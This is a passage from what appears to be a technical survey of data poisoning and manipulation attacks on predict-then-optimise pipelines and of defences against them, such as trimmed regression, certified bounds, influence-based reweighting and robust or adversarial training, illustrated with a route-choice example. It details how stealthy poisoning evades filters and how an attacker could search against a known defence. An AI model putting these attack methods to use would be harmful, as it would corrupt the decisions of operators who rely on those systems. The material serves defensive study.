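The model so far has one learning phase, after which the deceiver can safely act rationally. Rangers who keep updating their patrols would also learn from those later attacks. *Behavioral Learning in Security Games* (Nguyen and Sinha, 2023) studies this repeated case. At each step, the defender refits the behaviour model to all past attacks and patrol plans, then chooses a new plan. The attacker makes up to 50 attacks per step and maximises total utility over all steps, so it weighs the utility it loses by attacking a poor target now against the later benefit. There are no honest attackers, so all the training data come from the deceiver.

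An early attack influences every later model and patrol plan, and the plans become part of the training data. Nguyen and Sinha compute these effects by differentiating through the defender's learning and planning steps, round by round. Their attacker assumes that the defender uses projected gradient descent, but the simulated defender uses a different solver.

Each setting had 60 games, with 12, 20 or 28 targets and enough patrols to cover half the targets. The defender predicted the attacker's behaviour using quantal response or one of two more complex models, SUQR and SHARP. The table shows the attacker's average utility per step in four-step games with 12 targets, when the attacker assumed the defender used quantal response.

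| Defender's behaviour | Attacker's utility per step |
|---|---|
| Learns with quantal response | 1.03 |
| Learns with SUQR | 0.41 |
| Learns with SHARP | 0.20 |
| Both sides play the equilibrium, no manipulation | 0.03 |

An attacker who guessed the defender's model wrong usually still gained from manipulation, but gained less. The exception was in the 12-target games, where an attacker who assumed SHARP, the most complex model, did worse than without manipulation when the defender used quantal response. Nguyen and Sinha therefore recommend that an attacker who doesn't know the model assume a simple one. The gain per step was smaller over eight steps than over four, because the attacker keeps giving up immediate reward to deceive the defender while each new attack has less influence on the growing dataset. *The Art of Manipulation* (Nguyen and Sinha, 2022), a longer version of the paper,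 reports that the attacker also gained less when the defender could cover only 30% of the targets.

In the last row of the table, the defender uses the plan that is best against a fully rational attacker who can observe it. The attacker in these games was fully rational, so a defender who ignored the records and kept to that plan would have done better than one who learned from them. When the population includes honest attackers, the records contain useful information, and ignoring them hurts the defender.

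Theoretical work suggests the damage can continue indefinitely. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) constructs a sequence of attacker types that repeatedly misleads a defender who relies on past frequencies, so the defender's total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, found how the damage depends on the manipulator's budget in a related game. A leader sets incentives for a follower and tries to learn the follower's private type from noisy observations of its actions. The budget C_T limits the expected sum of the squared differences between the follower's actions and its honest responses over T rounds. Even with the best learning rule, the leader's total regret in the worst case is of order

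max{log T, min{C_T, T}}

Without manipulation, the leader's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If the follower's manipulation budget grows in proportion to T, so does the regret, and the average loss does not shrink to zero. However, more manipulation does not always increase regret for a particular learning rule. Güçlü and colleagues give an example in which the leader's estimates are biased and the follower's manipulation partly cancels the bias, so a small increase in the budget reduces the leader's regret before larger increases raise it.

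## Defences that filter or reweight the training data

Rangers can correct for a deceptive poacher because they have a model of how poachers behave. Most operators of predict-then-optimise pipelines have no such model of their attackers, so they must decide how far to trust each training record. Filtering discards suspicious records, while reweighting keeps every record but gives some less weight. The older defences of both kinds are designed to keep predictions accurate and don't account for the optimiser.

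### Trimmed regression

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) introduced TRIM, an early defence against deliberate poisoning of linear regression. The paper considers an attacker who adds p false records to n clean ones and chooses the false records' features and labels. TRIM assumes that the operator knows p.

1. Pick n of the n + p records at random and fit the regression to them.
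2. Calculate the fitted model's error on all n + p records.
3. Keep the n records with the smallest errors and refit on those.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the training loss stops falling.

The procedure always ends, because the loss falls in every round and there are only finitely many subsets. It took at most a few dozen rounds in the experiments. However, it may not end at the best subset. Suppose an attacker raises the last of the carrier's four labels by 0.63, and the operator tells TRIM that one record is false. Two of the four possible starting subsets lead to the correct slope of 2. The other two lead to a slope of 2.12, and with that slope the pipeline still chooses the wrong route.

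TRIM's guarantee covers only the best subset. Let a = p/n, and let L\* be the mean squared error of least squares on the clean records alone. The best subset has a total squared error of at most nL\*, because the n clean records are themselves one of the candidates. At most an of its members are false, so at least (1 − a)n are clean, and the average squared error on those is at most

nL\* / ((1 − a)n) = L\* / (1 − a)

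With one false record for every five clean ones, the limit is 1.25L\*. This holds against any attacker, including one who knows the defence. But the limit leaves out up to a fifth of the clean records, and the model may be badly wrong on those. That matters if the attacker wants to change a decision in a case that resembles those records.

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on data about house prices, loan interest rates and doses of the blood thinner warfarin, with up to 20% of the training set poisoned. Without a defence, the attacks multiplied the mean squared error by as much as 155.7. In one model, they changed the predicted warfarin dose by at least 139% for half of the patients. With TRIM, the error stayed within 1% of the error of a model trained on clean data. The attacks were designed for an undefended regression, so these results do not show how well TRIM works against an attacker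 who plans for it.

TRIM also needs most of the records to be clean. Kinsey's attacker may change every record slightly, which leaves no clean subset to find. If an attacker raises all four of the carrier's labels by 4.2%, the records still lie exactly on a line, so every error is zero and TRIM has no basis for rejecting any of them.

### Certified bounds on the damage

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much damage any attacker could do to a defended classifier. Their attacker knows the defence and the clean data, and adds qn false records to n clean ones. The defence discards every record outside an allowed region, then trains on the rest. For any weights w, define

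U(w) = average loss on the clean records + q · largest loss of any allowed record

Training minimises the total loss, so the trained model's total loss is at most that of any other weights w. The total loss for w, divided by n, is at most U(w). Since losses are never negative, the trained model's average loss on the clean records is also at most U(w) for every w, and the lowest value of U gives the tightest limit.

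The algorithm repeatedly finds the allowed record with the largest loss and adjusts the weights to fit it better. The records it finds form a candidate attack, which shows how close the limit on damage is to what an attacker can achieve. The limit assumes that losses on training and test data are similar, that the filter removes few important clean records, and that the loss is convex.

The certified upper limit on the error rate was 7% for telling handwritten ones from sevens and 10% for telling dogs from fish, even with false records equal to 30% of the clean ones. No tested attack pushed the error above 4% on either task. Film reviews were much easier to attack because their many irrelevant word features left room for harmful records inside the allowed region. Adding false records equal to 3% of the clean ones raised the error on reviews from 12% to 23%.

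In these tests, the filter used the true centre of each class. When it estimated the centres from the poisoned data instead, the attacker could shift them and place false records far outside the original region, and the error on the digits reached 40%. A filter therefore needs a reference that the attacker cannot change.

One could extend this bound to a pipeline by replacing the classifier's loss with the SPO+ loss, which is convex and never below the regret. The algorithm would then have to find the allowed record with the largest SPO+ loss. This is harder than finding the worst record for a linear classifier, which means minimising a linear function.

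### Poisoning that looks like ordinary data

An attacker can get past a filter that looks for large errors by keeping the errors small. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who tries both to damage the predictions and to avoid detection, and it varies the balance between these goals. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence. The tests cover linear regression and small neural networks, with up to 45% of the training set poisoned.

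The defences were TRIM, Huber regression (which limits the influence of large errors) and SEVER (which removes records with unusual gradients). When the attacker cared mostly about avoiding detection, most of these defences produced a less accurate model than no defence. Even against attacks aimed purely at damage, some helped only when fewer than about 15% of the records were false.

False records that look ordinary each do less damage, so the attacker needs more of them. With enough false records, the fitted line moves so far towards them that the clean records have the larger errors, and the filter removes the clean records instead. In a simulated example, TRIM began to miss false records when they made up about 24% of the data, even though it was given the correct number of false records.

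The comparison is somewhat unfair to the filters, because they discarded 40% of the records regardless of how many were false. When few records were false, much of the lost accuracy may have come from throwing away good data.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence called BayesClean, which does not require the number of false records as an input. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives an uncertainty for each prediction, and discards records whose labels are too far from the prediction relative to that uncertainty. False records that conflict with the clean ones increase the estimated uncertainty, so the filter allows larger deviations as poisoning increases. BayesClean outperformed most of the other defences when more than 20% to 30% of the records were false, and was competitive with them at lower rates. None of the attacks was designed to account for BayesClean.

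The tests kept only records whose labels were within half a standard deviation of the prediction. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that discards about 62% of the clean records. The printed rule is also wrong because it accepts a record if |y| ≤ |μ + 0.5σ|, where y is the label, μ the prediction and σ its standard deviation. A label of 0 would pass when the prediction is 10.

DUTI, another defence in the comparison, looks for the records that most increase the error on a small trusted dataset. It did well except on house prices, where it had only 8 trusted records for 13 features.

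### Why prediction error can miss the harmful record

These studies measured only the damage to predictions, but a change that barely affects accuracy can still switch the carrier's route. Suppose the carrier's costs vary around the line, so that its four records are (1, 3), (2, 3), (3, 5) and (4, 9). The least-squares slope is still 2, and at u = 4.8 the pipeline correctly chooses route B.

An attacker raises the third label from 5 to 5.9. The slope becomes 2.09, B's predicted cost becomes 10.03, and the pipeline switches to A. The mean squared error on the original records rises only from 1 to 1.06. The altered record also moves closer to the line and now has the smallest error of the four.

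If the operator sets TRIM to assume that one record is false, the best-fitting subset leaves out (2, 3), which is genuine. The slope rises to 2.18, and the pipeline stops choosing B at u = 4.59 instead of 4.78, further from the correct 5. Discarding one record in four is drastic, and would move the slope on the clean data too, to 1.71. But the basic problem would remain with a larger dataset, because TRIM ranks records by the size of their errors, regardless of how they affect the choice of route.

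### Measuring a record's influence on the decision

Zhang and colleagues designed their defence around that choice. In a linear programme with constraints Ax = b and x ≥ 0, some variables are zero at the chosen corner. Raising one of them, xₖ, while keeping the decision feasible moves the decision along an edge δₖ. The predicted cost changes by

sₖ = ĉᵀδₖ

for each unit of xₖ. This is the reduced cost of xₖ. The corner is optimal if no reduced cost is negative, and sₖ/‖δₖ‖ is the distance from the prediction to the boundary with the neighbouring optimality cone. In the original two-route example, the reduced cost of moving from B to A is 0.4.

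An influence function estimates how the trained weights would change if one record counted slightly more, without retraining. It comes from the same implicit differentiation that an attacker can use on the training problem. Zhang and colleagues combine it with the reduced cost to obtain the reduced cost influence function. For a linear predictor trained by least squares, the influence of training record j on sₖ for a validation record v is

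δₖᵀ(cⱼ − ĉⱼ) · u_vᵀΣ⁻¹uⱼ

where cⱼ is the recorded label, ĉⱼ the prediction for that record, and Σ the average of uᵢuᵢᵀ over the training data. The first factor measures how much the record's error favours one decision over the other. An error that raises the cost of both routes equally gives zero here, however large it is. The second factor measures how strongly the record affects predictions for occasions like v.

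The method needs a small set of clean validation records to tell which changes are desirable. For each one, the operator checks whether the predicted costs lead to the best decision. If they do, a training record is helpful when giving it more weight moves the prediction away from the nearest boundary. If they don't, a record is helpful when it moves the prediction towards a boundary beyond which the true cost is lower. Averaging these effects over the validation set gives each training record a score Ψⱼ and a new weight

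pⱼ = exp(λΨⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(λΨᵢ)

where λ, set to 0.05 in the experiments, controls how strongly the scores affect the weights. The operator refits the predictor and repeats the procedure, adding up the scores over five rounds. The validation records join the training set in each refit, with the largest weight given to any training record. The method solves the linear programme only for the validation records and never differentiates its solution. It does assume a smooth, strictly convex training loss, which suits two-stage training better than training on regret.

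Suppose the operator in the carrier's poisoned example has one clean validation record, with u = 4.8 and a cost of 9.6. One round gives the following scores and weights, with the weights scaled to average 1.

| Training record | Label minus prediction | Score | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0.91 | −0.58 | 0.97 |
| (2, 3) | −1.18 | 1.51 | 1.08 |
| (3, 5.9), altered | −0.37 | 0.71 | 1.03 |
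| (4, 9) | 0.64 | −1.64 | 0.92 |

Refitting the four training records with these weights gives a slope of 2.07. B's predicted cost falls to 9.96, and the pipeline chooses B again. However, the altered record has gained weight, and the genuine record (4, 9) has lost the most. The scores measure which way each record pulls the current model, not whether it was altered. They can help to repair a decision, but an operator who used them to find the altered record would wrongly pick (4, 9).

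Random noise with an average of zero increases the magnitude of corrupted records' scores but does not lower them on average. Zhang and colleagues prove that corrupted records get lower scores when each false label shifts towards a decision boundary and those shifts tend to oppose the changes that would help the validation records, but this result does not cover the random noise in their main experiments.

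### Results with random noise

The table shows how five rounds of reweighting changed average regret in the random-noise experiments described earlier and in one more experiment with a neural predictor. The last column gives the share of the increase in regret from noise that reweighting removed.

| Problem | No reweighting | Reweighting | All labels clean | Damage repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
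| Shortest path, linear costs | 1.003 | 0.944 | 0.851 | 39% |
| Shortest path, costs of degree 2 | 0.572 | 0.486 | 0.397 | 49% |
| Shortest path, costs of degree 4 | 0.348 | 0.290 | 0.234 | 51% |
| Random linear programmes | 0.356 | 0.345 | 0.279 | 15% |
| Shortest path, neural predictor | 1.432 | 1.451 | 1.345 | none |

The first three problems used a linear predictor, so the benefit remained even when the predictor was too simple to fit the true costs. A similar method, which scores records by their effect on the SPO+ loss, repaired about 30% of the damage in the first problem. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from taking decisions into account at all, and less from using reduced costs to do so.

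Repeated reweighting increased the regret with the neural predictor. Zhang and colleagues suggest that influence functions are less accurate for nonlinear models and that the errors build up from round to round. A simpler version, which adds a multiple of the score to each weight once, reduced the regret to 1.396.

Trimmed regression did better than reweighting against this kind of noise when it was given the true share of corrupted labels. In a shortest-path test with 20 features, it reduced regret from 0.960 to 0.854, compared with 0.909 for reweighting and 0.826 with clean labels. On random linear programmes, its regret was 0.287, compared with 0.345 for reweighting. The noise was large compared with the ordinary variation in costs, so the errors in the corrupted records were conspicuous.

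### How many clean records the method needs

Zhang and colleagues also varied the size of the validation set in a shortest-path problem with 500 training records, 20 features and noise in 20% of the labels. They compared reweighting against ordinary least squares on all the data and against a model trained only on the clean validation records.

| Clean records | Reweighting | No reweighting | Clean records alone |
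|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.060 | 0.986 | 1.185 |
| 20 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 1.247 |
| 50 | 0.935 | 0.963 | 1.037 |
| 100 | 0.909 | 0.952 | 0.956 |
| 200 | 0.869 | 0.918 | 0.887 |

With five clean records, the scores depend on too few decisions and reweighting does harm. It has little net effect with about 20 and helps with 50 or more. The model trained only on clean records performs worst with 20, probably because it then has as many records as features and can fit every record exactly, including the noise. With 200 clean records, it performs almost as well as reweighting.

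Reweighting is useful over a narrower range of clean-set sizes as the data get worse. When 30% of the labels were noisy, reweighting was best with 100 clean records, but training on the clean records alone was best when there were more. On random linear programmes with half of the labels corrupted, the five-round method was not the best at any clean-set size.

The paper's experiments are better evidence for the range than its theorem, which describes a similar range but compares upper limits on regret, under conditions that look impossible to meet. The lower end of the theorem's range exists only if each corrupted label shifts by more than 24 times the fitted model's largest error on any training record. Labels are corrupted at random, so two records with similar features can have labels that far apart, and no model could fit both so closely.

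### Corruption aimed at decisions

In an appendix to the paper, Zhang and colleagues tested corruption that targets decisions. In one test, they moved 30% of the labels towards the nearest decision boundary, and just across it where the budget allowed. This did almost no damage, with a regret of 1.241 on shortest paths against 1.242 with clean labels. None of the defences improved on ordinary least squares, but there was hardly any damage to repair.

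In another test, they shifted 40% of the labels by a larger fixed amount in the same kind of direction. The shifts were small compared with the ordinary variation in costs, but they changed the best decision for every corrupted record.

| Training method | Regret |
|---|---|
| Least squares, all labels clean | 0.826 |
| Five-round reweighting | 0.851 |
| Least squares, no defence | 0.859 |
| Huber regression | 0.873 |
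| Trimmed regression | 0.898 |

Trimmed regression was given the true share of corrupted labels but still did worse than no defence in 84% of the runs, because it discarded clean records as often as corrupted ones. Reweighting repaired about a quarter of the damage. This is the clearest evidence so far that a defence based on decisions can work when one based on prediction error makes the results worse.

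The corruption was still much weaker than a planned attack. It affected randomly chosen records and changed the best decision for those past occasions, whereas an attacker wants to influence a future decision. An attacker would choose records that strongly affect the target's prediction and alter them so that they all shift it in the same direction. The attacker would also take the defence into account, which the paper doesn't test.

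### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A convincing test would give the attacker a target occasion and a fixed budget, and include the whole defence in the attack calculation. For each candidate change to the data, the attacker would fit the model, run five rounds of scoring, reweighting and refitting, and then check which decision the pipeline makes for the target. Gradients would help only partly, because a score jumps when a validation record's predicted decision or nearest boundary changes. A direct search is feasible, though, because a scoring round takes about half a second on a laptop in the main shortest-path problem. At five rounds per candidate, an attacker could try a thousand candidates in about 40 minutes.

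The test should also vary what the attacker knows about the validation set. An attacker who knows its contents can look for cases it does not cover. If the model has a separate adjustment for public holidays and no validation record falls on one, false holiday records have almost no effect on the validation predictions. Their scores stay near zero, so they keep their normal weight and the pipeline makes worse decisions on holidays.

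An attacker who can corrupt the validation set could make the defence favour harmful records. A carrier might protect against this by measuring travel times with its own lorries, but it would also have to drive the routes it normally avoids, because the method needs the true travel time on every road.

The results should give the share of targeted decisions that the attacker changes and the regret in those cases, as well as the average regret. Searches against trimmed regression and against an undefended pipeline should also use the same attack budget. Each search against the defence should start from the best attack on the undefended pipeline, as well as from random changes.

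## Defences that change the training loss or the optimisation

Filtering and reweighting limit the influence of bad records. An operator can instead accept that some error will remain, and choose the decision that does best in the worst case over a set Δ of plausible errors:

min over x of max over δ in Δ of f(x, θ̂ + δ)

Here f is a cost and Δ is the uncertainty set. The same idea works in training, where the operator chooses the weights that minimise the loss when every record has its worst allowed error. The maximin patrol plan and the robust learners of Johnson-Yu and colleagues are both examples. Zhang and colleagues contrast their reweighting, which protects training, with robust losses that protect decisions at deployment.

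### A safety margin for the carrier

Suppose the carrier knows that route A costs 10 but allows for an error of up to 0.3 in B's predicted cost. It then chooses B only if the prediction is below 9.7. As long as the error is within 0.3, the carrier never pays more than 10. Without this margin, it could pay up to 10.3. On clean data, the margin moves the switching point from u = 5 to u = 4.85. Between those values, the carrier takes A although B is cheaper, and loses up to 0.3.

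The margin against high costs doesn't stop an attacker from changing the decision, and it also makes one attack easier. At u = 4.8, an attacker who wants the carrier on route A has to raise B's predicted cost by just over 0.1 instead of 0.4, so adding 0.16 to the last label is enough. An attacker who wants the carrier on B when B is the more expensive route has to lower the prediction further than before.

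### Features that are wrong at decision time

*Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*, by Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan, deals with features that are wrong when the pipeline makes a decision. With a linear predictor ĉ = Bu, a feature error e shifts the predicted costs by Be. The paper replaces Be with any shift δ of length at most λ, because keeping B in the uncertainty set would make training non-convex. This is a good approximation if B hardly changes the length of an error. In the paper's main experiment, which has 5 features and 30 costs, most shifts in the set could not come from any feature error.

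If length is Euclidean, the worst shift points in the same direction as the decision, and the robust decision is

x_R(ĉ) = argmin over feasible x of ĉᵀx + λ‖x‖

The penalty favours spreading a decision over several options. If the carrier's lorry cannot split its load, ‖x‖ is 1 for both routes and the penalty does not affect the choice. If it can, predicted costs of 10 for A and 9.6 for B with λ = 1 put about 35% of the load on A and 65% on B, at a predicted cost of 9.74 instead of 9.6. Raising B's predicted cost by 0.4 then moves only 15% of the load to A. If B's true cost were 6, this attack would raise the carrier's cost from 7.41 to 8 with the penalty, and from 6 to 10 without it. The penalty therefore makes the attack much less damaging, but the carrier pays 1.41 more when there is no attack.

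When the robust decision is unique, the training loss is

SPrO(ĉ, c) = max{0, cᵀx_R(ĉ) − cᵀx_R(c)}

This loss compares the operator's decision with the cautious decision they would make if they knew the true costs, rather than with the best one. In the example, a perfect prediction has zero loss, although the resulting split costs 0.14 more than sending everything by B. A prediction of 5 for B also has zero loss, because it leads the operator to send the whole load by B, which costs less than the cautious decision.

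This loss is not convex. As with the SPO+ loss, one can add and subtract the predicted objective and then bound the result, which gives

SPrO+(ĉ, c) = max{0, M + ĉᵀx_R(c) + λ‖x_R(c)‖ − cᵀx_R(c)}

M = max over feasible x of {(c − ĉ)ᵀx − λ‖x‖}

The paper defines M as a maximum over only the robust decisions for ĉ, but the convex problem it derives corresponds to a maximum over all feasible decisions, which is how M is written here. The paper's definition is not convex even in the split-load example. The maximum over all feasible decisions is convex and never below the SPrO loss, but it gives a perfect prediction a small positive loss, 0.03 in the example.

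#### When it beats ordinary SPO+

One theorem in the paper gives conditions under which the SPrO+ loss is no higher than the SPO+ loss for a given record. It assumes that ‖ĉ‖ ≤ C, that ‖ĉ − c‖ ≤ λ, and that

λ ≤ (cᵀx\*(c) − C‖x_R(c)‖) / (‖x\*(c)‖ + ‖x_R(c)‖)

with a positive right-hand side. These conditions cannot all hold. Since x\*(c) is the cheapest decision,

cᵀx\*(c) ≤ cᵀx_R(c) ≤ ‖c‖ · ‖x_R(c)‖ ≤ (C + λ)‖x_R(c)‖

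The numerator is therefore at most λ‖x_R(c)‖, so the fraction is smaller than λ. The only exception is when the best decision is x = 0, and then the fraction isn't positive.

A second result compares the average losses. It assumes that robust decisions based on predictions are larger on average, by some amount W, than those based on the true costs. The SPrO+ loss is then lower on average with a probability of at least 1 − K/(λW), where K grows with the size of the predictions and the number of decision variables. K contains an unspecified constant, so an operator cannot calculate this bound. A lower SPrO+ loss also doesn't guarantee lower-cost decisions, because the two losses use different benchmarks. The main evidence for the method is therefore experimental.

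#### The network-flow experiments

Caunhye and colleagues compared SPrO+ with SPO+ on the problem of sending 10 units through a network of 10 nodes and 30 arcs at the lowest cost. They trained the models on 100 clean records, then made 100 corrupted copies of the features, with random errors between −100% and +500% of each value. They set λ to 10% of the length of the largest predicted cost vector. Average regret was 10.3 with SPrO+ (standard deviation 2.9) and 32.5 with SPO+ (standard deviation 6.7). On a network with 20 nodes and 60 arcs, the averages were 7.8 and 28.6. Doubling λ on the smaller network narrowed the gap, but SPrO+ still did better in all 100 runs.

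A third method made the predictor cautious by assuming that every arc's cost was at its own worst value. Its regret was mostly between 38 and 85 on the smaller network. Raising the predicted costs this way leaves the optimiser as likely as before to jump from one corner of the feasible region to another.

These gaps are large, but the design may exaggerate them. As printed, the simulation draws each record's true costs around the average features, independently of that record's own features. A predictor would then lose nothing by ignoring the features, so large feature errors favour whichever method relies least on the features. The printed formula for regret also uses the ordinary optimiser for every method, while the discussion credits the robust optimiser, so it is unclear how much each part contributed. The paper does not report regret on clean test data, which would show any increase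 caused by the protection.

The experiments cover random feature errors at decision time. Nobody altered the training data, so they don't test poisoning.

### Adversarial training of the whole pipeline

In *E2E-AT*, Xu, Wang and Teng (2024) train a pipeline on the worst errors they can find during training. In their pipeline, which runs an electricity grid, a neural network forecasts demand from weather data, a quadratic programme schedules the generators, and a second programme corrects the schedule once actual demand is known. The most expensive correction is cutting off customers.

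The errors enter in two places. One is the weather features. The other is the susceptance of each power line in the second programme, which affects how power flows through the grid and which the forecaster does not predict. The recorded demand stays as it is. If s is the largest allowed change to a feature, the algorithm works as follows for feature errors:

1. Take a batch of records and start from some perturbation within the limit.
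2. Forecast demand, solve both programmes and calculate the total cost.
3. Differentiate that cost with respect to the perturbation, through the KKT conditions of both programmes.
4. Move each feature by 2s/7 in the direction that raises the cost, and move any value outside its limit back to the limit. Do steps 2 to 4 seven times.
5. Hold the perturbation fixed and update the network's weights to lower a weighted sum of the clean cost and the perturbed cost.

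Seven steps of this size are enough to cross the whole allowed range. The weights are fixed during the inner search, so it does not differentiate through training as a poisoning attack does. However, the search multiplies the number of solver calls by eight. To avoid this, Xu and colleagues use each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, repeat each batch seven times, and make a seventh as many passes through the data.

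The tests used 1,000 records and a modified 14-node grid. The table shows the average cost when training gave the clean and perturbed costs equal weight. (The paper's text and results seem inconsistent about which extreme of this weighting is ordinary training.) The second row differs because its network trained against feature errors that raised its forecast error, not the cost.

| Errors used in training | No attack | Features changed by up to 0.03 | Line data changed by up to 15% | Both changed |
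|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202 | 1,792 | 3,468 | 5,214 |
| Features, to raise forecast error | 437 | 1,126 | 3,882 | 4,624 |
| Features, to raise cost | 228 | 1,435 | 3,503 | 5,000 |
| Line data, to raise cost | 217 | 1,310 | 466 | 1,325 |
| Both, to raise cost | 239 | 978 | 508 | 1,054 |

Training against errors in both the features and the line data raised the cost on clean data by 19% and cut the cost under the combined attack by 80%. Training against changed line data also helped against feature errors, but training against feature errors gave no protection against changed line data. Random changes of up to 15% to the line data raised the undefended pipeline's cost only to 656, whereas changes chosen by an attacker raised it to 3,468.

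The table may understate the worst case, because gradient steps can miss the most harmful error. For 15 records, Xu and colleagues found the worst feature error exactly by writing the network and the KKT conditions as a mixed-integer programme. This error did more damage than the one found by 30 gradient steps.

All of these attacks take place after training. Still, the method should give some protection against one kind of poisoning. Suppose an attacker changes each record's features by at most s, as Kinsey's attacker does, and leaves the labels alone. The original features then lie within the range that the inner search covers around the altered ones. For any weights w,

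Σᵢ max over |δ| ≤ s of L(w, uᵢ + εᵢ + δ) ≥ Σᵢ L(w, uᵢ)

because δ = −εᵢ is one of the allowed choices. If the worst-case loss on the poisoned records is low, the loss on the clean records is low too, provided that the search finds the true maximum. This limits only the average over past occasions, so an attacker could still change one future decision, and it doesn't cover false labels.

### Noisy labels and small samples

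Regret in training compares a decision with the one that would have been best for the recorded costs. Those costs are a single random outcome, so the comparison can reward luck. If several decisions have the same expected cost, the ones with the most variable costs will most often look best in hindsight. Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith (2024), in *Robust Losses for Decision-Focused Learning*, propose three replacements for this benchmark:

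- the decision that does best when the recorded costs may be wrong by up to 50% each, with a limit on the total error
- the ten best decisions for the recorded costs, instead of only the best one
- the best decisions for ten blended cost vectors, each of which averages the record's own costs with those of one of its ten nearest neighbours

The first two leave the true gradient of regret unchanged, because the benchmark doesn't depend on the prediction. So they work only with surrogate losses such as SPO+, whose subgradient contains the benchmark decision. All the extra solver calls happen before training starts.

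Schutte and colleagues tested the losses on shortest-path and travelling-salesperson problems, with costs multiplied by random noise that left the average cost unchanged. With 100 training records, the new losses were significantly better than ordinary regret in 24 of 36 comparisons and never significantly worse. With 1,000 records, they were better in 13 and worse in 4, and three of the four were shortest-path problems without noise. The neighbour-based loss did best overall.

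These losses guard against sampling error and random label noise. Averaging over neighbours would give a false label less weight in its own record's term but add it to the terms of about ten other records, leaving its total weight unchanged. If an attacker shifts all the labels in a neighbourhood the same way, the average shifts with them.

Tan, Mao and colleagues, in *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization*, also target small samples, along with overly simple predictors and conditions that change after training. Their optimiser minimises the predicted cost ĉᵀx plus a penalty (γ/2)‖x‖², and they train the predictor through this penalised problem. In transport and portfolio experiments, this did at least as well as training for the ordinary optimiser and adding the penalty afterwards. The advantage was clearest with few records, many decision variables or a badly specified predictor.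 However, their convex training loss is reliable only when γ is below a threshold. Above it, the predictor can remain suboptimal however much data it has.

An attacker might use this same penalty to smooth a private copy of a linear problem. With it, a small change in the prediction moves the decision by at most the size of the change divided by γ. But the penalty also gives the real pipeline a useful gradient for an attacker to follow.

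### Avoiding rare but large losses

Operators may care more about the worst days than about the average. A common measure of performance on those days is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. In *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026) train predictors to reduce the CVaR of regret without changing the optimiser.

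Minimising the worst regret can lead to a different choice from minimising the worst cost. In their example, one route always takes 30 minutes and another usually takes 40, but takes 5 on one day in ten. The first has the lower worst-case time, but its regret over the worst tenth of days is 25 minutes, compared with 10 for the second. A planner who minimises the CVaR of regret therefore picks the second and travels for 36.5 minutes a day on average instead of 30.

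The method, RESTRO, multiplies each record's training gradient by

1 / (1 + exp(−β(ℓᵢ/η − 1)))

where ℓᵢ is the record's loss, η is a high percentile of the losses in the batch, and β sets how sharply the weight rises around η. On four kinds of problem, this substantially reduced the worst regrets when some decisions had much more variable costs than others. The guarantee assumes that the training records come independently from the same distribution as future ones. It also multiplies the allowance for sampling error by ten when the target is the worst tenth.

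Poisoning breaks that assumption, so the weighting can do harm. A false record that conflicts with the others has a high loss, so it gets a high weight, whereas trimming would remove it. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, call training on the CVaR "the opposite of robust estimation" in this sense.

In an extreme case, the carrier chooses the slope that minimises the largest prediction error in its four records instead of the mean squared error. An attacker who can alter only the label of the first record, (1, 2), then has to add just over 0.42 to it to switch the route at u = 4.8. Under least squares, the attacker has to add more than 2.5.

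Another approach models the whole range of possible costs. *Gen-DFL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a generative model to produce plausible cost vectors, then minimises the CVaR of the cost over those samples. On the hardest shortest-path task, its average relative regret was 13.4%, compared with 81.8% for SPO+. On a hospital-bed task, it did slightly worse than four of its seven competitors. These comparisons measured average regret, so they give little evidence of protection against the worst outcomes.

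Calculating regret during training requires the true distribution of costs, which is unknown, so Wang and colleagues estimate it with a second model fitted to the available data. They prove that the resulting error in the training loss is at most proportional to the distance between the fitted distribution and the true one. An attacker who poisons the data can increase that distance. In the two tests on real data, the costs used to evaluate the decisions also came from a model of this kind. An operator who did the same with poisoned records could miss the damage, because the evaluation would contain the same error.

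### When the attacker also shifts the uncertainty set

A worst-case guarantee for a decision holds whatever caused the prediction error, as long as the true value lies within the uncertainty set. But if the operator estimates that set from the training records, an attacker who poisons those records can change both the prediction and the set.

Suppose the carrier uses the largest error on its training records as its safety margin. If an attacker raises all four labels by 4.2%, the change that TRIM cannot detect, the margin stays at zero and the pipeline switches to route A, as it would with no defence. The defence also lets the attacker change the decision without changing the prediction, by enlarging the margin. Raising the first label from 2 to 2.42 and lowering the second from 4 to 3.79 leaves the slope at 2, so B's predicted cost is still 9.6. But the largest error is now 0.42, so the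 worst-case cost of B is 10.02 and the carrier chooses A.

Li and colleagues treat poisoned training data and a later shift in conditions as separate problems. Their attacker can inspect the clean sample and replace a share ε of it with any records. The learner turns the worst-case shift into a penalty on the size of the weights, and replaces ordinary averages of the training features with estimates that a minority of false records cannot move far. The error in the worst-case loss is of order √ε, so quadrupling the number of false records at most doubles the bound.

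This theorem guarantees protection against both problems at once, but only for losses that depend on a single linear prediction and grow at most in proportion to it. That rules out squared error, which grows faster, and the SPO+ loss of a routing problem, which depends on a whole vector of predicted costs.

An operator who knows the attack budget can base the margin on it instead of the training errors. If an attacker can change each of the carrier's labels by at most 0.2, the least-squares prediction at u = 4.8 can move by at most 0.32. If B's predicted cost on a day with u = 4.8 is more than 0.32 away from 10, the attacker cannot have changed the route. This calculation is simple because the attacker can change only the labels and the predictor is linear. For a neural network, the operator would need certified bounds on the trained weights.
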